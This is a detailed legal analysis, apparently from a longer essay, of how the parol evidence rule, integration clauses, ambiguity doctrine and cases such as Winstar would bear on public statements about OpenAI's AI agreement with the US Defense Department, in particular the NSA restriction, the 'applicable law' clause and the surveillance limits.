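The parol evidence rule determines which promises belong to the contract, not what they mean, and the LexisNexis guide warns lawyers against confusing the two questions. A party who offers an email to show what "monitoring" means in a signed clause is not trying to add a promise, so the rule does not bar the email. Federal courts instead decide whether to consider it by asking whether the word is ambiguous.

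Parties who want to add a term therefore have a reason to present it as an explanation. McAbee argued that the height limit merely explained text that let the Corps do work "necessary and incident" to its project. The Federal Circuit did not accept that the lack of a limit made this permission unclear. It thought that capping the Corps' dumping at a height found nowhere in the text, even if the project needed more, would strip the words of their plain meaning.

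Mulligan's reply about "applicable law" is an explanation, since the phrase is in the published contract and she was asked what it meant. The bulk-data statement is also an explanation, at least in form, because Waters offered it as the practical meaning of the limit on "unconstrained monitoring". The parol evidence rule does not exclude either remark, though the contract language each one explains must still meet the test for ambiguity.

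The fixed-law statement is harder to classify. If OpenAI argues that "applicable law" means the law at signing, it is explaining a term. But the blog post also claimed that the Department would have to keep to current standards even if the law changed. If no signed provision deals with later changes, the Department could answer that OpenAI, like McAbee with its height limit, is asking for a new promise.

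The no-plans assurance does not explain any particular contract term. It describes what the Department thought of the law and what it intended to do. Reading it as a prohibition would add a new term to the contract, and the 2 March wording is a better source for that prohibition anyway.

The rule does not exclude a document for every purpose. In *Nova Group/Tutor-Saliba v. United States*, a dispute over a pier, the trial court admitted an internal government memo about a problem at a nearby quay wall. The contractor objected under the parol evidence rule, but the Federal Circuit held in 2023 that the rule did not bar the memo, according to PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO*. An executive's post could likewise be admitted as evidence of what someone knew or when, even if it could not supply a contract term.

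### When the statement was made

The parol evidence rule covers only what the parties said or wrote before or at signing. A later statement, such as an executive's post, does not change the contract by itself. It can modify the contract if both sides agree to it and someone with authority agrees for the government. It can also be evidence of how the parties understood the contract while performing it.

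OpenAI signed the amendment for classified networks on 27 February, according to The Intercept. Altman described the deal to staff that same day and then announced it on X. Nobody has published the time of the signature, so his remarks to staff may have come before it and his post after.

The blog post appeared the next day, but part of it reports an earlier statement. The parol evidence rule does not apply to OpenAI's explanation that the contract refers to laws "as they exist today", because OpenAI was commenting on a contract already signed. The rule does apply to the no-plans assurance. OpenAI reported it on 28 February, but a court would look at when the Department gave it, which was during the talks, before the contract was signed.

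It is harder to tell whether the rule applies to the statements of 2 March, because the contract was changing. The added wording was still unsigned when Axios published *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, and the following morning *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) described the terms as still under renegotiation. The NSA statement and the bulk-data statement came after the February amendment, but if the parties signed the new wording on 3 March or later, both statements came before that signature and the rule could apply to them.

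A signature would help OpenAI by making the limit on using purchased data a firm contract term. It could also hurt OpenAI, because the Department could then argue that the parties had written down everything they had agreed about surveillance and that the promise about the NSA was not included. The strength of that argument would depend on the scope of the new document. A short amendment about domestic surveillance might not affect promises on other subjects, but one with a clause like Freedom's probably would.

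The rule can also protect a company. If OpenAI's signed agreement is complete and omits the draft's request for "minimal refusal rates", the Department cannot use the draft to claim that OpenAI promised such models. The public cannot check whether the request was omitted, because the government blacked out all the text in the 27 February amendment under the same heading, which covers testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models".

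### Whether the AI agreements have an integration clause

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Its articles on them do not mention an "entire agreement" article, the usual title for an integration clause. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because journalists have little reason to report standard legal text and the government redacted many of the pages.

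The agreements probably contain an integration clause. Model prototype agreements from DARPA, the Department's research agency, state that the document is the entire agreement and replaces earlier understandings, oral or written. They also require written consent for changes. Other offices do not have to use those models, but government lawyers and a company the size of OpenAI would both be familiar with such a clause. If the original 2025 agreement contains one, it probably still applies, because government modifications usually leave unchanged terms in force.

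An "order of precedence" article ranks the documents that make up a contract, so that the parties know which one prevails if, say, the main text conflicts with an attachment. The clause that GSA proposed for civilian AI purchases includes such a ranking and places the government's terms above any contractor policies. An order of precedence article could decide whether the "all lawful purposes" clause prevails over an attached usage policy. It would not give a blog post any force, because a post is not one of the ranked documents. The Intercept's articles do not mention an order of precedence either.

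### The NSA statement and the published text

OpenAI's statement about the NSA is more exposed to the parol evidence rule than its other claims about the contract. The company wrote that the Department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the service. According to Nolan, Mulligan said that the agreement would bar the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency from using it unless the parties signed a separate modification.

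The published contract text does not contain this restriction. OpenAI introduced the two added sentences with the words "The new language reads". The NSA statement appears above them in the company's summary, where OpenAI describes what the new language does and then reports that the Department "also affirmed" the point about the agencies. This order suggests that the affirmation was separate from the new wording.

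The restriction could still be in a part of the contract that OpenAI has not published. Before the March wording existed, Mulligan said that the contract did not cover Title 50 intelligence work, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown relayed this remark (Fortune, 2026). The February text may therefore already have had some exclusion. If so, the parol evidence rule is irrelevant, because the restriction is a contract term and the blog post only describes it.

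Two signs point against this. The published text has a paragraph on "intelligence activities", so the parties expected some intelligence use, although military units outside those three agencies also do intelligence work. When OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept in September what the signed agreement reflects, he listed the three red lines and did not mention the NSA. The omission proves little because his statement was short and dealt with the red lines, but he could have used it to confirm the restriction.

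If the restriction is in no signed document, the outcome depends mainly on whether the agreement has an integration clause.

### The NSA statement with an integration clause

If the agreement has an integration clause like the one in *Freedom NY*, and the parties signed the March wording after the Department gave its affirmation, a court would start from a strong presumption that the writing is complete. To rebut it, OpenAI would have to show that the document is obviously incomplete or that the clause resulted from fraud or mistake.

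The text does not look obviously incomplete. It sets out what the Department may and may not do with the system, and a contract can work without a list of forbidden agencies. OpenAI might point out that Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", but rushed parties can still sign a final document. The parties also went back to the text within days to improve its surveillance terms, and they could have added a sentence on the NSA then. *McAbee* suggests that a court would count that omission against OpenAI.

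To prove fraud, OpenAI would have to show that the official knew the assurance was false, or never intended the Department to keep to it, and that OpenAI signed because of it. Nothing public suggests this. A clause like McAbee's, in which the company acknowledges that nobody made any other promise, would make it harder to prove that OpenAI relied on the assurance. Even if OpenAI succeeded, it would normally win the right to cancel the agreement, not an order keeping the NSA off the system.

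The doctrine of mistake would help only if both sides had meant to include the restriction and the drafters had left it out by accident. A court could then correct the document, a remedy called reformation, but only with clear and convincing proof. The most useful evidence would be an agreed draft that contained the restriction. OpenAI's blog post weakens this argument because the company published the new wording and the NSA statement side by side without suggesting that the statement was missing from the wording.

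OpenAI could instead argue that the affirmation was a separate agreement. The company and the Department do sign separate agreements, such as the US Cyber Command training deal that Poulson described, but that deal came months before the affirmation. OpenAI would need to show that the parties intended the affirmation to be its own contract and that OpenAI gave something in return. *Freedom NY* also weighs against this argument, because Thomas described his letter as separate from the modification and the court used that description against him.

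If the affirmation came after the last signature, the presumption of completeness would not matter, because an integration clause does not cancel promises that the parties make later. But OpenAI would have to prove a modification, and agreements with an integration clause often require changes to be in writing. A blog post by one party would not meet that requirement.

If all these arguments fail, the NSA statement is not part of the contract. The permission for "all lawful purposes" would let the agency start using the system without breaching the contract, unless some unpublished term prevents this. OpenAI's only remaining claim would be estoppel, based on its reliance on the assurance.

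### The NSA statement without an integration clause

Without the integration clause, OpenAI has a real argument that the written document is incomplete. No presumption of completeness would apply, and a court would decide from the text and the circumstances whether the parties meant the document to contain their whole agreement. OpenAI could say that it signed a quick amendment to an older prototype agreement during a public crisis and left several matters to informal understandings. It could add that the Department planned a working group with the AI companies to keep discussing privacy and national security. The Department would answer that a forum for future talks does not prove that the parties had already made an unwritten promise.

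If the court found the agreement only partially integrated, OpenAI would still have to show that the NSA restriction is consistent with the text. The Department would say it is not, because the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and an exception outside the text would narrow a permission that looks unlimited. McAbee's contract similarly allowed whatever was "necessary and incident" to the project. OpenAI's best reply is that the clause is about purposes and the restriction is about users, so the Department as a whole could still use the system for every lawful purpose even if three of its agencies could not use it. That distinction is plausible, but it is weakened because some lawful purposes, such as large-scale signals intelligence, are mostly the NSA's job.

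OpenAI's bigger difficulty is the test of natural omission, which is whether the parties would naturally have left the term out of the written contract. Courts usually believe businesses that say they left out a minor working arrangement, but the NSA restriction was not minor. Critics had spent the weekend asking whether OpenAI's models would be used for mass surveillance, and the parties rewrote the surveillance terms in response. It would be odd for them to agree that the country's best-known surveillance agency could not use the system and then leave this out of the new text. Secrecy does not explain the omission, because OpenAI announced the restriction publicly.

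OpenAI would also have to prove that the Department made the promise. Its blog post is only one side's account. An email from the agreements officer confirming the promise, sent before the signature, would be far better evidence. That email might be enough to add the restriction to a contract that had no integration clause. If the contract had one, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Thomas, who lost despite his letter.

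## Ambiguous terms and the meaning of "applicable law"

The parol evidence rule does not exclude Katrina Mulligan's reply about "applicable law", because she was explaining words in the signed text. A federal court would still disregard the reply unless those words are ambiguous, that is, have more than one reasonable meaning in the context of the whole contract. So the legal weight of OpenAI's claim that the contract holds the Department to law and policy as they stood at signing depends first on how judges decide whether a term is ambiguous.

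### How a federal court reads a contract

Federal judges start with the written contract and ask what it would mean to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances of the signing. They read the whole document and prefer an interpretation that gives effect to every part. If the meaning is plain, they apply it. If a term has two or more reasonable meanings, they look at extrinsic evidence to determine what the parties intended when they signed. If that doesn't settle the meaning, they apply tie-breaking rules.

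The strict version of this method comes from the Federal Circuit's *Coast Federal Bank, FSB v. United States* (2003), which twelve judges decided instead of the usual three. In 1987 Coast, a savings bank, took over another whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $347 million. A federal agency contributed $299 million in cash, and the contract let Coast count that money toward the capital it had to hold. Coast argued that this credit was permanent, so it never had to write off a matching accounting asset called goodwill. It relied partly on testimony from people involved in the deal.

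But the contract applied ordinary accounting principles except where it provided otherwise, and those principles required Coast to write off the goodwill over 12.7 years. The Federal Circuit held that the text was clear and that testimony could not contradict it.

The Federal Circuit's *TEG-Paradigm Environmental, Inc. v. United States* (2006) is closer to the AI agreements because the contractor had statements from the government's side that supported its reading. TEG had agreed to remove asbestos from two San Francisco apartment towers until no traces of debris or residue were visible. It sued the housing department, HUD, partly for making it clean the pores and cracks in the concrete. A HUD employee had written in an email that the inspector was reading the contract in a "fanatical mode", and HUD's technical adviser had written that nobody expected TEG to extract residue from the pores.

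Neither document helped. The court held that residue in a crack can be visible and that the contract therefore covered it. It used extrinsic evidence only to confirm this reading, citing a remark TEG made on a conference call before bidding that showed the company understood how strict the standard was. A Department official's post supporting OpenAI's reading of a clear term would probably help no more than the adviser's letter did.

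The court made an exception for words with a special meaning in a trade. It relied on an asbestos industry standard to decide that TEG had to treat any debris or residue as if it contained asbestos. OpenAI could use this exception only if people in defense contracting ordinarily used "applicable law" to mean the law in force at signing, and no public evidence suggests that they do.

If the evidence does not settle an ambiguity, a court may read the term against the party that drafted it. The main limit on this rule is that a contractor cannot benefit from it if the ambiguity was so glaring that the contractor should have asked about it before signing (*Metric Constructors*, a 1999 opinion in a dispute with NASA, reproduced by the law firm Cohen Seglias).

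### Whether outside evidence can reveal an ambiguity

Judges and scholars disagree about whether a court should look at extrinsic evidence before it decides that a text is clear. In *Coast Federal*, the Federal Circuit repeated its rule that extrinsic evidence may not create an ambiguity in clear language. The *Restatement* takes the opposite view, that words almost never have a plain meaning outside their context. California's Supreme Court agreed in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. G.W. Thomas Drayage* (1968) and let a party use extrinsic evidence to show that apparently clear words meant something else, provided the words could reasonably bear that meaning.

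The Federal Circuit has not been entirely consistent about when trade practice can help interpret a contract. In *Metric Constructors* it reasoned that trade practice can show that a term that looks clear is in fact ambiguous. *TEG-Paradigm* confined such evidence to terms of art. Even the strict approach allows some context, because it assumes a reasonable reader who knows the circumstances in which the contract was signed.

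Under the strict approach, a judge who found "applicable law" clear would never consider Mulligan's reply. Under California's approach, the judge would look at the evidence before deciding whether the term was clear, but emails and drafts from the negotiations would matter much more than an explanation that one side gave afterwards. The difference could matter more to a developer whose model reaches the Department through another contractor, because a state's law usually governs the agreement between the two companies.

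### Why one side's intention does not count

Mulligan wrote that OpenAI "intended" the phrase to mean the law at signing. American courts do not interpret contracts by asking what one party privately meant. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1911 that a party would be bound by the usual meaning of its words even if twenty bishops proved that it had meant something else, unless there was a mutual mistake or something similar. The Court of Claims, the Federal Circuit's predecessor, applied the same principle to government contracts in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. United States* (1971). Otherwise a party could escape an inconvenient term by testifying that it had meant something else, and the other party could not rely on the signed text.

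Mulligan did not say that anyone had told the Department what OpenAI intended. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten post by anonymous readers who had consulted a national security lawyer, noted that OpenAI's chief strategy officer had made a similar statement. That is further evidence of what OpenAI thought, but it doesn't show what the Department agreed to.

OpenAI's staff did not all read the text the same way either. Howard and Versweyveld quote Leo Gao, an employee, who wrote that the published excerpt was "all lawful use" followed by wording that was mostly window dressing. OpenAI's intention could carry more weight if the Department knew about it when it signed, which would depend on what OpenAI told it during the negotiations.

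### Howard and Versweyveld's argument

Howard and Versweyveld argue that the rest of the paragraph places almost no limit on the permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes". In their reading, "consistent with applicable law" adds nothing to "lawful", and "operational requirements" are whatever the Department's operations need. The military could write the "well-established" safety protocols itself. The limits on weapons and other high-stakes decisions apply only where another rule already requires human control or approval. This reading of the published text is largely right, but it does not settle whether the outside rules are those in force at signing or at the time of use.

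Howard and Versweyveld argue that courts judge whether a contract is lawful by the law in force when a party performs it. Their main example is *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911). In 1871 a railroad gave a couple free passes for life to settle their injury claims. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honoring them, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the deal. Howard and Versweyveld conclude that the meaning of "lawful purposes" must change with the law.

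This works if the law becomes stricter. If Congress banned some military use of AI, the contract could not make that use lawful. But critics of OpenAI's deal worry that the law will become looser, and *Mottley* does not prevent a party from promising to do less than the law allows. A railroad that had promised never to carry explosives through a town could keep its promise after Congress legalized the shipments. Likewise, the Department could keep following the 2026 rules after they were relaxed, if it had promised to.

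The same gap weakens Howard and Versweyveld's argument that a government cannot contract away its power to legislate. They cite *Stone v. Mississippi*, in which the state chartered a lottery company, banned lotteries a year later and won in court. OpenAI's reading would only limit what the Department does with one company's product, and Congress could still pass any law. They reply that the Department would be reluctant to support a law that contradicted its own contract, but that is a political effect, and the cases they cite are about legal limits.

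Their argument from drafting practice is better. Parties who want the law at signing to govern can include a "freezing" or "stabilization" clause, which is mostly found in international investment agreements. Such a clause would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. The published text does not contain one, and OpenAI presumably published the language that best supported its claims.

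The ordinary meaning of the phrase also favors them, because the law "applicable" to a use is the law that applies when the use happens. The Supreme Court reads statutes in a similar way. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), it explained that a statute's reference to a general body of law adopts that law as it stands when a question arises, while a reference to a specific statute usually adopts the version that existed when the referring statute was enacted.

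OpenAI could say that both the old and the new law apply, so that the Department must always meet the stricter one. This would avoid the absurdity of calling a newly banned use "lawful", and it fits the company's blog post. But it is a strained reading of "applicable law". A federal court would probably find the phrase clear, read it to mean the law as it changes over time, and not consider Mulligan's explanation.

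### OpenAI's best reply

OpenAI's best reply relies on the only usefully dated reference in its contract, the sentence on testing that cites DoD Directive 3000.09 of January 2023. Howard and Versweyveld consider this sentence a statement of fact that creates no duty, but that is doubtful because the sentence uses the word "must" and appears among the contract's working terms, and courts try not to leave a sentence without effect. The parties also had little reason to add a date if they meant whatever version was in force at the time of use.

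Federal contracts sometimes hold contractors to a rulebook as it stood on a specific date. A standard clause in the Forest Service's *Contract Clauses* requires builders on Defense Department projects to follow the version of an Army safety manual "in effect on the date of the solicitation".

OpenAI could also cite the Federal Circuit's *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. U.S.* (1993). In December 1985 NASA agreed to use its "best efforts" to launch ten of Hughes's satellites on the space shuttle. Challenger broke apart the next month, and the government later stopped most commercial shuttle launches. One clause of the agreement incorporated a government policy of a specific date, and another made the contract subject to US law and policy in general. The court held that the specific clause prevailed, so the government could be liable for changing its policy, according to LexPlug's case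 summary, *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. The United States*. In 2001 the Federal Circuit upheld an award to Hughes of $102,680,625.

If OpenAI's weapons paragraph works the same way, the dated sentence would prevail over "applicable law" where the two conflict. However, that sentence is about testing, so it would protect OpenAI if the Department dropped its testing requirements but would not prevent changes to the rules on human control. A court might also find that the sentence refers to the directive without making the whole directive part of the contract. In *TEG-Paradigm*, the Federal Circuit held that even a work plan attached to the contract was not part of it, because the contract expressly incorporated other documents but not that one.

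The other references do not tie the contract to the law as of a particular date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978" are part of the names of laws that Congress has amended many times, so they don't suggest that the parties wanted surveillance law as it read in 1978. Executive Order 12333 and the "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence are cited without dates. The Department could therefore argue that the parties knew how to date a reference and did so only once.

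If the parties signed it, the 2 March wording gives OpenAI a stronger argument on surveillance than the fixed-law statement does. A court that wanted to give every part of the wording some effect would probably treat the ban on domestic surveillance as a separate promise, which would still apply if surveillance law became looser. The Department could argue that the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", limit the ban to what the law already forbids. But the next sentence extends the ban to purchased personal data, and that extension would mean very little if the ban only repeated existing law.

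If a court did find the fixed-law question ambiguous, OpenAI could offer its blog post and Mulligan's reply as evidence, but both came after the February signing and give only one side's view. The closest government support is Jeremy Lewin's post about "certain existing legal authorities", but "existing" may mean only that the authorities already existed.

The tie-breakers would not help much either. The Department wanted the "all lawful purposes" clause, so a court might read it against the Department. But the two sides negotiated the paragraph, and a rule against the drafter gives no clear answer if both sides drafted it. The Department could also argue that the ambiguity was obvious, since a member of the public spotted it within days from a short excerpt, and that OpenAI therefore had a duty to ask about it before signing. Courts developed that duty mainly for companies bidding on contracts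 the government had written, so it might apply less strongly to a negotiated OT.

### What *Winstar* decided

Howard and Versweyveld call *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) the most directly relevant case. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, many savings banks, known as thrifts, were failing, and the federal insurance fund could not afford to close them all. Regulators persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. In return, the buyers could count "supervisory goodwill", the gap between what a failed thrift owed and what it owned, toward the capital that regulators required. Congress ended this treatment by law in 1989. Regulators then seized two of the three thrifts in the case, and the third survived by raising private capital. The Supreme Court held, 7 to 2, that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages.

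One of the three contracts required a company called Statesman to comply with "all applicable statutes". Howard and Versweyveld say the Court held 7–2 that this clause covered future laws as they arose. Justice Souter's opinion does read the clause that way, but only three other justices joined that part. Justice Scalia, writing for himself and two others, agreed that the government was liable but did not rule on the clause.

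The government was also the party that relied on the clause, citing Statesman's duty to obey the law as a defense. Justice Souter agreed that Statesman had to obey the new capital rules, but he found nothing in the clause that stopped it from suing over a separate promise that the government had broken. This supports Howard and Versweyveld's reading of "applicable law", but also helps OpenAI, because a general duty to follow the law did not cancel a specific promise elsewhere in the contract. Howard and Versweyveld mention that the government may owe damages when the law changes, but not that the thrifts won.

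The opinions do not support their further claim that the justices made clear that clauses fixing the law should be assumed invalid. Justice Scalia wrote that governments do not ordinarily agree to limit their legislative powers, but he treated this as a presumption about what the parties intended and found that the thrifts had overcome it. Justice Souter thought that another clause, on accounting, tended to "lock in the then-current regulatory treatment" of goodwill.

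Justice Souter explained the government's promise as a kind of insurance. He borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow. Nobody can make it rain, so the promise means that the speaker will pay if it doesn't. Likewise, Congress remained free to change the capital rules, but the government had agreed to bear the cost if it did. Souter described the *Hughes* agreement the same way.

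### Regulators' letters and a post on X

*Winstar* may give only limited help to a company that relies on a public statement. Some of the promises in that case were in letters and other papers outside the main agreements, but the agreement of Glendale, one of the three thrifts, allowed for documents of this kind. It did not mention goodwill, but its integration clause made an exception for resolutions and letters that the regulators issued at the same time. The regulators' resolution approving the merger referred to a letter from Glendale's accountant and to a memorandum that allowed the accounting treatment.

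The government argued that these papers only described its policy at the time, which the Supreme Court found implausible. The integration clause had made the papers part of the parties' agreement, and without the promised treatment Glendale would have been insolvent by about $460 million as soon as it took over the failing thrift. No sensible buyer would have taken that risk based on a policy that regulators often changed.

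The Department could make the same argument against OpenAI, that the contract describes current policy and promises nothing about the future. OpenAI would have a weaker answer than Glendale. Glendale's letters came from the regulators who made the promise, but Mulligan's post came from an employee of the company that wants to rely on one. The published text doesn't make her post, or any other public statement, part of the contract. OpenAI's deal would also still be worth having if the law changed, so a court would have less reason to think that the company must have bargained for protection against such a change.

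In a separate opinion in *Coast Federal*, Judge Michel suggested that later regulation or policy could arguably cancel a concession made only in a "side letter", but not one in the agreement itself. Coast's negotiator had insisted on putting the capital credit in the agreement for that reason. To be in Glendale's position, OpenAI would need something like a letter from the agreements officer, dated at signing, listing the laws and policies the Department would follow, and a clause making the letter part of the agreement.

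### The clause tied to "Department policy"

OpenAI's fixed-law statement is weakest on autonomous weapons. The contract's limit on them applies only if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Astral Codex Ten reports that, as far as its contributors know, only the Department's own policy regulates autonomous weapons specifically. If so, the limit depends mostly on "Department policy", which the Department can rewrite without OpenAI's consent.

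The word "requires" is in the present tense, so it most naturally refers to the policy in force when the Department uses the system. The date on Directive 3000.09 comes in the next sentence, which is about testing, and applying that date to the earlier sentence would be a stretch.

OpenAI could argue that this reading makes the Department's promise empty. Justice Scalia made a similar argument in *Winstar*, writing that if the government had promised to regulate the thrifts in a certain way only for as long as it chose to, it would have promised nothing. But OpenAI's clause still has some content under the Department's reading, because the Department must follow its policy until it formally changes it and must follow any statute that Congress passes. A court may therefore find the promise weak but not empty, and courts do not strengthen a promise because it is weak.

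The duty of good faith gives OpenAI a little more protection. In *Centex Corp. v. United States* (2005), the Federal Circuit held the government liable for a tax law that took back a benefit the government had provided for in its contracts with thrift buyers. If the Department amended its directive mainly to get around OpenAI's clause, OpenAI could claim bad faith. A general revision that covered every autonomous weapon would be much harder to challenge.

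The current policy is also ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten notes that the directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the government has called "appropriate" a flexible term. Because the contract refers to "human control" instead, the Department could say that its policy never requires human control, so the limit does not currently apply to any weapon. OpenAI could answer that the parties used "human control" as shorthand for the directive's standard, since otherwise the reference to Department policy would have no effect.

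Both readings are reasonable enough that a court might consider extrinsic evidence, so it is more likely to look at OpenAI's explanations here than when interpreting "applicable law." But the most useful evidence would be what the two sides told each other before signing about how much human involvement the clause required, and none of that is public.

### Sovereign acts and clauses that fix the law

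Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government does not have to pay damages when its own "public and general" acts, such as laws or orders, interfere with its contracts. The leading case is *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). Horowitz bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it by a certain time. Another federal agency then stopped rail shipments of silk, and the price fell before his order arrived. The Supreme Court denied him damages because the embargo was a general measure and a private seller would have had the same excuse.

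Howard and Versweyveld think this doctrine might defeat even an explicit clause fixing the law. They cite *Conner Bros. Construction Co. v. Geren* (2008), in which the Army shut a contractor out of a base after the September 11 attacks and the contractor could not recover its costs. The Federal Circuit called the doctrine inherent in every government contract.

The sovereign acts doctrine excuses the government when a public act prevents it from performing a contract. A looser law or policy would not prevent the Department from keeping a stricter promise, so the defense would matter only if a new law or order required the Department to use AI in a way the contract forbade. Even then, the government might have to pay if it had agreed in advance to cover the effects of its sovereign acts. Justice Souter's opinion in *Winstar* quotes several decisions that allow such agreements.

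Under a related rule, courts will not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Four justices in *Winstar* thought this rule did not apply to a promise to pay for losses from a change in the law, because the government could still make the change. They gave a contract to buy food for the army as an example of one that limits no sovereign power. A restriction on one company's software is fairly similar. A court order to stop a military operation would be much less like the food contract, and a court would be very reluctant to issue one without clear language in the contract.

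A clause that did what OpenAI described would not be hard to write. It could define "applicable law" and "Department policy" as those in force on the date of signing, require the Department to also obey any stricter rule adopted later, and provide that a looser rule does not permit a new use until both parties amend the agreement. The published text contains no such clause. An unpublished part of the agreement may contain one, in which case the contract itself would support the fixed-law statement, without the blog post.

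Under such a clause, OpenAI would have no financial loss to claim for, whereas Hughes had lost the shuttle launches it had bargained for. A right to suspend the service after a change in the law would be more useful to OpenAI, because it could use that right without first proving a loss in court.

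## Shared understanding and silence after a public statement

Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended carries little weight because nothing public shows that the Department knew of that intent before signing. If the Department did know how OpenAI read a term and signed without objecting, a court could hold the Department to that reading. This is the best legal route for using a public statement, because OpenAI could offer a post or an interview as evidence of what the Department knew without having to prove that it became part of the contract.

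### A reading the other side knew about

Under the general rule in section 201 of the *Restatement*, if both parties gave a term the same meaning, that meaning governs. If they gave it different meanings, a court asks what each party knew, or had reason to know, about the other's meaning when they made the agreement. One party's meaning prevails if the other side knew of it and the first party had no warning that the other side disagreed. If neither party has that advantage, neither is bound by the other's meaning, and they may not have agreed on the point.

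Suppose a landlord rents out a shop "with parking", and the tenant says before signing that she takes this to mean the whole yard. The landlord has only two spaces in mind but signs without objecting. A court would probably read the lease to include parking in the whole yard. If the landlord had answered "two spaces" and both had signed anyway, her remark would no longer help her.

Courts and contract boards cite *Cresswell v. United States* (Laramore, 1959), a Court of Claims case about a payment dispute between an asbestos importer and GSA, for the rule that an agency is bound by a contractor's interpretation if it knows of that interpretation and signs without objecting. In *Perry and Wallis, Inc. v. the United States* (1970), a case about work at the White House, the same court said that a party who enters a contract "willingly and without protest", knowing the other side's interpretation,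 must accept that interpretation. State tribunals also use the rule, and the Maryland State Board of Contract Appeals (2018) extends it to a party that only had reason to know of the other side's interpretation.

The argument from shared understanding failed in *WPC Enterprises, Inc. v. United States* (1963). The government said the contractor had accepted its reading at meetings before the award, and a contract appeals board agreed. The Court of Claims treated acceptance as a legal question that it could decide for itself. It had testimony from both sides about the meetings and an internal memorandum that a contracting official wrote after one of them, and it ruled for the contractor. A company that relies on a conversation should expect similar scrutiny.

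In *Community Heating & Plumbing Co. v. Kelso* (1993), the contractor argued that the Navy had to accept the contractor's reading because it had known of that reading and not objected. The Federal Circuit answered that clear wording controls. Silence can help a court choose between two reasonable meanings, but it cannot add a meaning that the wording does not support.

### Conduct before a dispute

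Courts also look at how the parties behaved before their dispute. In *Blinderman Construction Co. v. United States* (1982), a contractor had to install meters in occupied Navy apartments, and the parties later disagreed about who had to get the workers inside when residents did not cooperate. The Federal Circuit said that the parties' own interpretation of a contract before a dispute deserves great weight. The Supreme Court applied the same idea in *United States v. Gibbons* (1883), where a builder had agreed to rebuild a burnt workshop at the Norfolk Navy Yard on the walls that the fire had left "uninjured". The Navy had already taken down the parts of the wall it thought damaged, and the Court used those circumstances to work out which walls the parties meant.

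The *Restatement* has a related rule for contracts that are performed many times. If one side repeatedly does something under the contract, and the other knows about it, has a chance to object and accepts it, a court gives that pattern great weight. This evidence is more reliable than what either side says afterwards, because the parties weren't acting with a lawsuit in mind. These are rules of general contract law, so they should apply to OTs as well as FAR contracts.

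To use either rule, OpenAI would have to prove that the signed term is ambiguous and can be read the way OpenAI reads it, and that officials whose knowledge counts knew of that reading. The Department must also have had an occasion to object and stayed silent.

### Whether the contract can bear the bulk-data statement

Kate Waters said that, in practice, the limit on "unconstrained monitoring" bans "bulk, open-ended, or generalized" collection and analysis. The limit may well be ambiguous. Transformer pointed out that "unconstrained" is so vague that any constraint might take an activity outside it. The limit also covers only "private information", and the Department could say that purchased data is not private.

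Waters's reading fits "open-ended" well, because the term is close to a synonym for "unconstrained", but it fits "bulk" less easily. An analyst could search the location records of a million people for a written purpose, within a time limit and with a supervisor's approval, and that search would be both bulk and constrained.

The clause also requires consistency with Executive Order 12333, which allows bulk collection from foreign targets even if they are talking to Americans (*OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract*, QOSHE, 2026, copied from Forbes). A court could therefore find that the clause bans open-ended monitoring but not all bulk analysis.

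Boaz Barak's version, which expressly covered data from brokers, is even harder to support with the February text. The 2 March wording supports his version better because it mentions purchased information.

### Who knew of OpenAI's reading

The Department was following the public argument. According to Axios, it went on a "messaging spree" that weekend to assure people that it did not intend to spy on Americans. On 28 February, Emil Michael cheered the deal on X, writing "Onwards @sama" (reproduced in TheWrap, 2026). Altman then went to him to rework the surveillance terms. Michael therefore had reason to know, in general terms, what OpenAI was telling the public.

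It is harder to prove that he knew of one sentence a spokesperson gave a news site, and harder still to prove that the agreements officer did. The Department could also ask which reading it should have known, since Mulligan had conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying commercial datasets, while Barak said that the agreement did not allow the system to analyse them. The Department could hardly have accepted a reading that OpenAI's own staff had not settled on.

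Barak's claim that the interpretation "is shared between both sides" would be much more useful to OpenAI if the company could document it. He said OpenAI's legal and policy teams had worked with the Department on the point. Emails confirming this would let OpenAI argue that both sides gave the words the same meaning, without relying on silence.

But Barak named nobody at the Department, and he promised more detail on purchased datasets within days. New contract wording followed. The Department could argue that the parties would not have needed the new wording if they had already shared his reading. OpenAI could answer that the new sentence begins "For the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use to clarify what they think a contract already means.

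### When the Department had to object

Waters gave her explanation three days after OpenAI signed the February amendment, so it cannot show what the Department knew on 27 February. OpenAI would need to rely on a later contract document. If the parties signed the 2 March wording, that document is the most useful. The agreements that the Department announced on 1 May, which *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) lists, may also serve, as may the paperwork that extended the original OpenAI prototype agreement to June 2027. A document that repeated the surveillance limits would help OpenAI more than one that only changed a date.

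The Department had no general duty to correct a contractor's remarks to the press. OpenAI could have resolved this by sending its reading to the agreements officer before the next signature and asking whether the Department disagreed. There is no public evidence that it did. Henry Thomas tried something similar in *Freedom NY*, but his letter added promises to a complete contract. A letter explaining an existing ambiguous term would not have that problem.

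OpenAI told The Intercept that the Department had proposed the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it in its feedback. If that is right, it suggests that the two sides object to each other's wording in private, while they exchange drafts. The lack of a public rebuttal to Waters therefore proves little, because the Department may have corrected her in an email.

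### Objecting during performance

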